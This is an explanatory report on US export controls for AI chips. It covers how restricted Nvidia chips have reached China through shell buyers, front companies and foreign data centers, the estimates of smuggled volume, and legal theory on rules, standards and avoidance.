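# How export rules for AI chips and computing power can resist rerouting through third countries

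## What do the chip export rules restrict, and who sells the chips?

The United States government uses export controls on AI chips to decide who abroad may buy the processors that train and run large AI models. The first controls took effect in October 2022 and mainly targeted China, and the government has rewritten them several times since. The latest version, in force since November 19, 2026, is an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments on it. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and AMD is a distant second.

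Restricted chips have still reached Chinese users. Some passed through companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other third countries, which are neither the exporter nor the restricted destination. Others stayed in data centers abroad, where Chinese companies rented them over the internet. A government can respond by requiring permission for sales to countries such as Malaysia, as it does for sales to China. It can also require sellers to ask who the buyer is, who owns the buyer and what the chips are for. Which approach works better depends a good deal on how the law applies to a chip and how many intermediaries handle it.

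### Licenses, and why American law applies to a chip in Malaysia

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. They are part of its Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover many goods besides chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, trace much of BIS's trouble with enforcement to a small budget and outdated technology, and doubt that the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap.

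A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The seller applies, naming the buyer, the destination and the intended use, and BIS decides together with other departments. BIS publishes in advance whether it expects to approve an application (a "presumption of approval"), expects to refuse it (a "presumption of denial"), or has no default ("case-by-case review").

Exports, reexports and in-country transfers can all require a license. If a server builder in California ships a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips to a distributor in Singapore, that is an export because the machine leaves the United States. If the distributor sells it to a company in Malaysia, the shipment from one foreign country to another is a reexport. If the Malaysian company then gives the machine to another firm in Malaysia, or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. Renting out the machine's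 computing power doesn't fall into any of these categories, so BIS added a separate control on data centers in November 2026.

BIS can require a license for the reexport and the transfer even though no American company takes part in either, because its authority depends on the item, not the seller's nationality. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the regulation of exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, and an American item stays under that jurisdiction however often it changes hands. Avellar and Grunewald quote the phrase "the law follows the goods" from US government guidance.

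Most AI chips are not American goods in the ordinary sense. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and a chip can travel from Taiwan to Malaysia without passing through the United States. The foreign direct product rule places such chips under the EAR if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Practically every advanced chip plant depends on American tools, so the rule covers nearly all advanced chips. In November 2026 BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips, which *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls a major development. In the same interim final rule, BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025,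 a worldwide licensing scheme that it had never enforced.

Enforcing the claim abroad is harder. BIS can act alone to impose civil penalties on a foreign firm, but a criminal case requires a Justice Department indictment and then an extradition. Avellar and Grunewald also think it may be impractical to trace a foreign company's chips unless its government has agreed to cooperate, since tracing requires the company's records and perhaps a visit to its premises.

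### Which chips need a license

Every item on the US control list has a classification number. The main one for AI chips is 3A090, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain such chips. Products that contain a controlled chip but are classified under another heading, such as encryption equipment, carry the suffix ".z". Older texts from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) call all of these "advanced computing items". *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the BIS rule of November 2026, calls them "advanced SI items", because an executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage.

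Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends chiefly on its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts this as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers, and multiplying by it makes chips that do many low-precision calculations comparable with chips that do fewer high-precision ones. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result is used.

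Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the standard server version of the H100. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips over zeros. The regulation counts performance without sparsity, which is half as much, or 989.5 trillion operations (494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates) per second. The TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832, usually rounded to 15,800. The result is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip does twice as many operations at half the length. The plug-in card version of the H100 is slower, with a TPP nearer 12,000. Researchers who add up chips of different models often give totals in H100-equivalents.

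A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, the strictest paragraph. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Weaker chips can also fall under 3A090 if their performance per square millimeter of silicon is high enough, which stops a buyer from assembling the same power out of many small, dense chips. These thresholds date from October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) simplified the calculation used in the 2022 version, though it disagreed with a commenter's complaint that only a small group of experts could understand that version.

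### Which countries and which buyers

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and a country can belong to several at once. Country Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns. D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology, which in 2023 included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. For these purposes China includes Hong Kong, and BIS usually names Macau separately but treats it the same way. Sending a 3A090 chip to a country in any of these three groups generally requires a license, with an exemption for some close partners. Since November 2026, sending one to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil has also generally required a license.

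Whether a sale needs a license depends on the buyer as well as the destination. Selling to a company in Malaysia or anywhere else also requires a license if the company's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in D:5 or Macau. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign companies, institutes and people whom the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy, and sellers need a license to supply them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps a rule extending the list to affiliates of listed companies suspended until January 10, 2027.

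### What China may lawfully buy

Until the end of 2025, BIS reviewed applications to send chips like the H100 to China under a presumption of denial. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, which he called a tariff (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The H200 has the same rated computing performance as the H100 and more memory.

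The Bureau of Industry and Security made this a formal rule on January 15, 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). License applications for China and Macau now get case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does not, because its B200 has a TPP above 35,000.

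To qualify, the seller must certify that the exports will not delay orders from American customers, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before they leave the country. The Chinese recipient has to screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS expected the looser policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

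The new policy applies only to chips that go from the United States to a user in China or Macau. Reexports from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Chinese firm might get a license for H200s in Shanghai, but BIS would by default deny it one for the same chips in a Malaysian data center.

US approval of chip sales to China has not guaranteed delivery. By May 2026 the US government had cleared sales of about 272,000 AI accelerators to Chinese customers, including Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, according to Bloomberg figures cited in ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026). In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*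 (2026). Beijing was issuing its own import licenses case by case. The first deliveries under those licenses were reaching China in August, but most of each buyer's US allowance, which *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts at up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. That condition fits poorly with the January policy, since keeping the chips in Hong Kong would satisfy both governments but keeping them in Malaysia would not.

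Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, called Hopper, in its third quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that on November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would sell no more, even though it had US approval. Jensen Huang, who had arranged the H200 sales with Trump, has since returned as chief executive, so the halt may not be permanent.

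A company that can buy an H200 openly has less reason to buy a smuggled one through a middleman. But that option came late and lasted a few months, and it never extended to Blackwell chips. Chinese buyers without a rare exception have always had to look for those abroad or on the black market.

### From the designer to the data center

Some large customers buy directly from Nvidia. Many others buy complete servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, and much of the trade goes through middlemen. Avellar and Grunewald describe two layers of middlemen. A handful of big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers. They supply resellers, which are numerous, small and spread around the world.

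A chip may go from TSMC's plant to Nvidia, then to a server builder, a distributor, a reseller and finally a company that runs a data center. That company may then rent the machine to customers unknown to the earlier sellers. Each seller looks at its own buyer. Nvidia knows the server builder and the builder knows the distributor, but neither has a contract with the reseller's customer. Under current law, neither is responsible for what happens after a resale unless it has "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the chips. Diversion means sending a controlled chip to a user or country other than the declared one.

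The original seller's checks therefore usually stop at the distributor. From the reseller onward, small firms do the screening. They may be far from any American regulator, and some may care more about making the sale than about where the server is going. A check at the time of sale also does not show where a server is a year later. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing documents down the whole chain is not feasible, and that the practical use of such tracing is to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not themselves selling to prohibited customers.

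The strength of the checks also depends on what the law requires of the seller. A bright-line rule depends on a fact specified in advance. Under the Malaysian license requirement, for example, a seller only has to check where the server is going. A standard requires judgment about the particular case, and the most important standard in this field is "knowledge". In the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller who noticed warning signs and went ahead may be liable without having been told anything. Two honest officials could read the same emails and disagree about whether the seller knew. Some tests of the buyer are bright-line rules, however. The location of an ultimate parent's headquarters is a fact, like a delivery address, though it is easier to hide.

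People get around both sorts of rule, either lawfully (avoidance) or unlawfully (evasion). Avoidance means using a gap in a rule without misstating any facts. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections between chips, which kept it under one of the limits then in force. The chip's design was no secret, and BIS closed the gap a year later. Evasion means breaking a rule by lying, as when a reseller signs a statement that servers will stay in Malaysia while already arranging to send them to Shenzhen.

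The November 2026 rule contains both a bright-line rule and a standard. Its license requirement for five named countries depends on the destination. The data center control applies anywhere in the world, but only if the seller has "knowledge" that the chips will supply significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in D:5 or Macau.

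## How do restricted chips reach China through other countries, and in what numbers?

Chinese users have obtained restricted computing power through other countries by five main routes. On two of them the chips never enter China.

1. A shell buyer in a third country. A company with little business of its own, in Malaysia for instance, orders servers, states that it will use them itself and sends them on to China.
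2. A US front company. A company in the United States buys chips for a hidden Chinese customer and exports them under the name of a false foreign end user.
3. A data center with missing chips. A real cloud company in a third country buys chips for its own data centers, and some of them go on to China.
4. An overseas subsidiary. A Chinese company buys openly through a subsidiary abroad and uses the chips there.
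5. Rented chips. A Chinese company pays to use chips that another company owns and keeps abroad.

Routes that use shell buyers, US front companies or data centers with missing chips depend on illegal evasion. Using subsidiaries or renting chips is legal avoidance where the rules leave a gap, as they did for most rentals until November 2026. One company can use more than one route. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba, which US rules then allowed, while American investigators were examining whether other Megaspeed chips had gone to China.

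Smuggled chips sell for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts the smugglers' profits from three reported deals at about $140 million, compared with BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them. The CNAS researchers found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, and the listed stocks implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers warned that the data was probably unreliable.

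In *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, Gerut (2026) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who called diversion "a recipe for failure" because the company does not service diverted systems. Chinese customers have evidently been willing to pay a premium anyway.

### Shell buyers in Southeast Asia

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers built by Super Micro, a California company. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order about $2.5 billion worth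 of servers in 2024 and 2025.

Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China without the required license. At least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

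The false claim in this case was that Company-1 would use the servers itself. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records so that Super Micro would approve the orders. They also say, in a passage Epoch AI quotes, that Company-1 could not store or use so many servers. If so, someone could have caught the false claim by comparing the size of the orders with the company's buildings and power supply, even though the documents appeared to be in order.

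When Super Micro audited the servers at Company-1 in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas because the real machines had already gone to China. They allegedly used thousands of replicas during the scheme. They later prepared some of the ones from the audit, with serial-number stickers attached, for a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels could have missed the diversion. Prosecutors' public evidence includes encrypted messages and security-camera footage of Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 well before the charges became public, but Epoch AI does not say what first made officials suspicious.

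Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro faces no charges. It blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

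Singapore authorities made three arrests in early 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reported that servers from Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, had gone to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Prosecutors charged four companies in the case in July 2026.

In mid-November Singapore also charged Shi Bingzhe and two companies where he was an officer, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Police allege that the two companies obtained 917 servers from another Singapore firm, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025 (EconoTimes, *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case*, 2026). Shi faces 41 charges of consenting to money laundering by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Singapore has now charged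 five people and six companies, and nothing in the charges connects the 917 servers with Megaspeed.

The servers changed hands inside Singapore before they left, so a server maker's checks might have reached Aperia but not the firms that Aperia supplied. The charges also differ from the American ones. Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, lists fraud, fraudulent trading and money laundering against the other four people, but no export offense. Singapore's prosecutors are basing their case on lies told to get the servers, so they may be able to win without proving where the servers ended up or that anyone broke an American rule.

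Some smugglers declare the chips as other goods. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected 72 server units in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. The shipper had declared ordinary computer parts, but the officers found AI chips worth about $13 million. The customs department said that smugglers were using Malaysia as a transit point (The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026)). A physical search at a border can expose falsely declared goods, but usually not a false end user.

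### Front companies in the United States

In Florida, prosecutors allege that Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li used a fake property company in Tampa, Janford Realtor, to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to Gerut, prosecutors told the court that 400 A100s got through between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100 is the generation before the H100, and the 400 chips equal 126 H100-equivalents. Law enforcement disrupted two further attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other involving 50 H200s, which the government was seeking to forfeit in May 2026.

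In this case, the company's line of business was misrepresented. A real estate firm has no obvious use for data center chips, so a seller who asked what they were for had reason to be doubtful.

Hao Global, a Texas company, has pleaded guilty. Its shipping papers misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI reports that 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. This case and Sun's guilty plea are among the few public accounts of chip smuggling supported by more than allegations.

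A smuggler can easily name a false end user. Court documents for one sale of 205 H100s list a company called "Metacarbon" as the end user. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a much larger attempt and shows how such a claim can fail.

In October 2023 Tommy Shad English of Atlanta ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company, supposedly on behalf of a company in Thailand. Six hundred of them contained a chip that required a license for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going there. Prosecutors allege that English and two partners, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng, intended the servers for Chinese buyers from the start, and that the Thai company was the customer only on paper. English paid more than $20 million toward the order in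 January 2024.

English then asked the hardware company to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about an upcoming compliance review. The company replied that Zheng's firm was in China, and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company among the recipients. In February the chip's manufacturer tried to verify the Thai end user and couldn't, and the sale never closed. In April English ordered 500 more servers from the same hardware company in the name of a second Thai company, and that deal failed too.

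Prosecutors filed criminal complaints against all three men in March 2026, but the allegations remain unproven. By May, Zheng was in custody without bail, and the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

If the account is right, checks on a buyer can work when somebody contacts the supposed end user directly and takes a strange answer seriously. The certificate alone was no safeguard, since English was willing to sign a false one. It is much harder to learn how often such checks fail, because an order that gets through looks like an ordinary sale until somebody investigates.

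### Megaspeed and its missing chips

Megaspeed is the main case of a real operator whose chips investigators cannot fully account for. Thairath Online, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reported that the company imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Those figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. More than half of the chips were Blackwells. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips in Megaspeed's servers.

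The difference of 50,000 chips doesn't prove that they went to China, since they could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not count. But American officials had also noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its known data centers could hold, according to Tom's Hardware. A delay in installation is a weaker explanation for that.

The US *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) dates the start of BIS's investigation of Megaspeed to 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. By then Megaspeed had been importing chips for about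 two years.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and maintains frameworks for complying with US export controls. In November 2026 it announced an audit of its inventory. Nvidia first replied to the Bloomberg report, according to a version that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted, that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed was wholly owned and operated outside China, with no Chinese shareholders.

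Even if that is correct, a company with no Chinese owners can pass a test of its ultimate parent and still send chips to China. Nvidia also has a stake in the question. In early December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he had seen no evidence of diversion. Around the same time, Nvidia delayed its quarterly filing while it examined possible export control violations. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

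On December 8 prosecutors made the most direct link yet between Megaspeed and diverted chips when they added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the Super Micro case (US Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment*, 2026). Shao allegedly paid for servers with Nvidia chips on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. Prosecutors say he used his own companies as fronts to hide the real customers from suppliers. One of these companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

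Super Micro had blocked Megaspeed in February 2025. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the charges and press coverage, reports allegations that Sun then told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's compliance checks, and that Liaw asked him to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company instead. If that is true, the block stopped Megaspeed from buying under its own name, but the business moved to a different name in a country that few people would think of as a smuggling route. Japan is also not among the five countries that BIS added to its license requirement in November 2026.

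Shao is a fugitive, believed to be in China. Megaspeed faces no charges. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore's police found no offense by Alice Huang but warned her and barred her from re-entering the country, and their investigation continues. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent imported AI hardware on to other countries (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*).

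### Estimating the total

Known cases are only a starting point for estimating the total, because smugglers try to avoid detection. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China in violation of the controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power at that time and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied more than half of China's AI computing power.

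Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many restricted chips reach China. The diversion method starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and the resale method starts with chips for sale in China.

For the diversion method, the researchers listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors and journalists described, leaving out attempts known to have failed, such as the Thai orders. The alleged quantities total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers then discounted this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. They assumed that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of the Super Micro servers reached China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Finally, they scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, using a median detection rate of 25%.

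A rough version of the calculation shows how much the detection rate matters. Taking the midpoints for Super Micro and Megaspeed leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, which brings the number down to roughly 150,000. So:

total smuggled ≈ 150,000 ÷ detection rate

If investigators and journalists have found 25% of the smuggling, the total is about 600,000. If they have found only 10%, it is 1.5 million. If they have found 80%, it is about 190,000, which is less than the raw sum of the allegations because the method discounts them. Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random, gives a median of about 530,000 for this method and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

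The 25% detection rate is a judgment based on other crimes. Epoch AI looked at detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and reasoned that catching one repeat smuggler often reveals earlier shipments. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a footnote puts the upper end at 60%. Chip smuggling might be easier to detect than tax evasion because there are few suppliers and the servers are bulky and expensive. It might also be harder, since much of the evidence is in countries where American investigators need permission to look. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody currently has a good way to choose between 10% and 80%.

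The resale method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends gives under 8,000 chips and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million, so the method can't produce a precise estimate. Epoch AI then added chips imported by buyers without a dealer, assuming that about 82% of chips go through middlemen. The result is a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

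Epoch AI blended the diversion and resale estimates, giving more weight to diversion because the indictments contain specific quantities. Even so, the blended figure of 660,000 is much closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging random draws from them pulls the median upward.

The two methods agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent. Several dealers in the case list also appear in the evidence on resale, and both methods rely on the same few newspaper investigations. It is sometimes impossible to tell whether they count the same chips. For example, the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China from April to July 2025, while a US ban on Nvidia's weaker H20 chip was in force, and that many of them were in Super Micro servers. Some of these may have been the same servers that Company-1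 allegedly diverted.

Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modeled small shipments through shell companies and large purchases by real cloud providers acting as fronts, which match the shell-buyer and missing-chip routes. In its median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 6% of the capacity China acquired that year for running AI models and 10% of what it acquired for training them. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk then extended the CNAS figure into 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% intervals in brackets.

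| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

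The estimates agree more closely on the number of chips than on computing power. Epoch AI assumed that newer models made up more of the total, with Blackwells accounting for about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. That seems reasonable, since the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations both involve large numbers of Blackwells. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the CNAS figure and much of the structure of Epoch AI's resale method comes from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the error affects all three to some extent.

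### Which routes the chips took

Nobody has estimated how much of the total came by each route, but Epoch AI's case list allows a crude count of the allegations. Super Micro accounts for half of the 282,000 H100-equivalents alleged, Megaspeed for 39%, and the Singapore fraud case for 5% to 6%. Hao Global, Janford Realtor and ALX Solutions, another American company, add up to about 1%. Most of the rest comes from Chinese dealers whom journalists interviewed.

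These shares may not hold for smuggling as a whole, because large schemes attract attention and a single one can skew the figures for years. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged quantity, so the shares would change greatly if either turned out to be much smaller than alleged. Small shipments by US front companies might be a minor part of the trade, or they might be harder to notice.

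In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as unrelated because reports named Nvidia and Aivres, another server maker, as Megaspeed's suppliers. But prosecutors allege in the December indictment that the Super Micro defendants also diverted servers for Megaspeed. The list might therefore count some chips twice, although servers ordered through a Japanese company may never have appeared in Megaspeed's Malaysian and Indonesian imports.

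Epoch AI counted only chips that physically entered China, so its totals leave out rented chips and chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought and kept abroad. Stopping all smuggling would leave those two routes open. A rule that closed the rental route would not lower the 660,000 figure, and might raise it if customers who could no longer rent turned to smugglers.

The totals also aren't broken down by which rule failed. A server that went to China through a shell buyer in 2024 or 2025 got past two license requirements, one for the destination and one for the buyer's parent company, with one false statement about the end user. There is no count of the chips that either requirement kept out, because a sale that a seller refuses or a buyer never attempts usually leaves no public record.

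Chinese government purchasing records identify a few of the final customers. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by the Washington research nonprofit C4ADS, covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, often inside larger orders and through regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products. That is a tiny fraction of the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025. Most buyers are probably private companies that do not publish their contracts, so purchasing records are of little help in tracing most of the chips.

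Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, so it predates the January 2026 policy that let some H200s into China and the November license requirement for five more countries. The 2026 arrests may have disrupted some of the larger networks, and Epoch AI expected they might reduce the flow, but no comparable estimate for 2026 exists yet.

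## What does legal theory predict about avoiding rules and avoiding standards?

Legal scholars have studied how people get around bright-line rules and whether vaguer standards would stop them. Most of this work concerns tax and accounting, so applying it to AI chips takes some inference.

### What rules and standards cost

The usual starting point is economic analysis. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when officials decide what the law requires. They settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, but leave much of the content of a standard to a court or agency that looks at the conduct afterwards.

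A rule generally costs more to write, because officials have to gather information and settle the hard cases in advance. A standard costs more to use. Each seller has to work out what it means for a particular sale, perhaps with a lawyer, and a judge may have to do the same work again later. For either kind of law:

total cost = cost of writing it + (number of cases × cost of applying it to one case)

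The rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases passes a break-even point:

break-even number of cases = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per case

A rule suits a question that comes up thousands of times a year, while a standard suits one that comes up rarely or looks different each time. Every chip sale has a country of delivery, so BIS can decide once which destinations require a license, and sellers can look up the answer. But hardly anyone needs to know whether a property company in Tampa has a plausible use for A100s, and no official would think to write a rule about it.

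Kaplow also expects people to follow the law more closely when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A seller who would need an expensive legal opinion may guess instead.

Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate choice from when officials decide its content, so a country list with exemptions for particular companies is still a rule. The frequent complaint that rules catch too many cases or too few is therefore partly about simplicity.

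### Why avoidance changes the calculation

Kaplow's comparison works best when the number of cases of each kind is roughly fixed. David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that taxpayers change those numbers. If a rule taxes ordinary transactions correctly but taxes a rare one too lightly, legislators might reasonably ignore the rare one. Once tax advisers notice it, though, their clients start using it and it becomes common. The legislators then write another rule, advisers find gaps in that one too, and the law keeps growing.

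Weisbach proposes keeping rules for ordinary transactions and adding an anti-abuse standard, which lets officials disregard a transaction arranged to exploit a rule. The rules can then stay fairly simple because their drafters don't have to anticipate every odd transaction. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, also accepts that avoidance schemes can make complicated law unavoidable.

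Nvidia's H800 followed this pattern, because nobody had much reason to make such a chip until the October 2022 rule created demand for it. After BIS closed that gap, Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits. BIS might instead have kept the first limit and added a standard against chips designed to fall just below it. Nvidia would then have had less to gain from the H800, but it would also have been less sure which chips it could lawfully make for China.

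This kind of move is called regulatory arbitrage. Victor Fleischer, in an abstract posted in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), describes it as taking advantage of a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. For example, a Chinese developer can train much the same model on 1,000 H100s in Shanghai or on 1,000 rented ones in Malaysia, but until November 2026 only the first arrangement generally needed a license.

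Replacing the rule with a standard would not by itself have closed that gap, because a rental involved no regulated sale to judge.

### Creative compliance

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan use the term "creative compliance" for obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) draws on interviews with British and Australian lawyers, accountants and regulators. Their clients looked for gaps in the law, exemptions they could fit into, and precise thresholds they could stay just outside.

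For example, British financial firms avoided national insurance contributions, a payroll charge, by paying bonuses in shares. The government extended the charge to anything traded on a recognized exchange, so the firms switched to fine wine, which was easy to turn into cash but didn't trade on an exchange.

A more elaborate device, the "orphan subsidiary", exploited a test of ownership. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of its board. So A took exactly half of the shares and its bank took the other half. Each appointed half the directors, but A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. On a board of four, A could cast four of the six votes, so it controlled B but could leave B's debts out of its group accounts. Companies could use a similar method to avoid a chip control that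 depended on a percentage of ownership.

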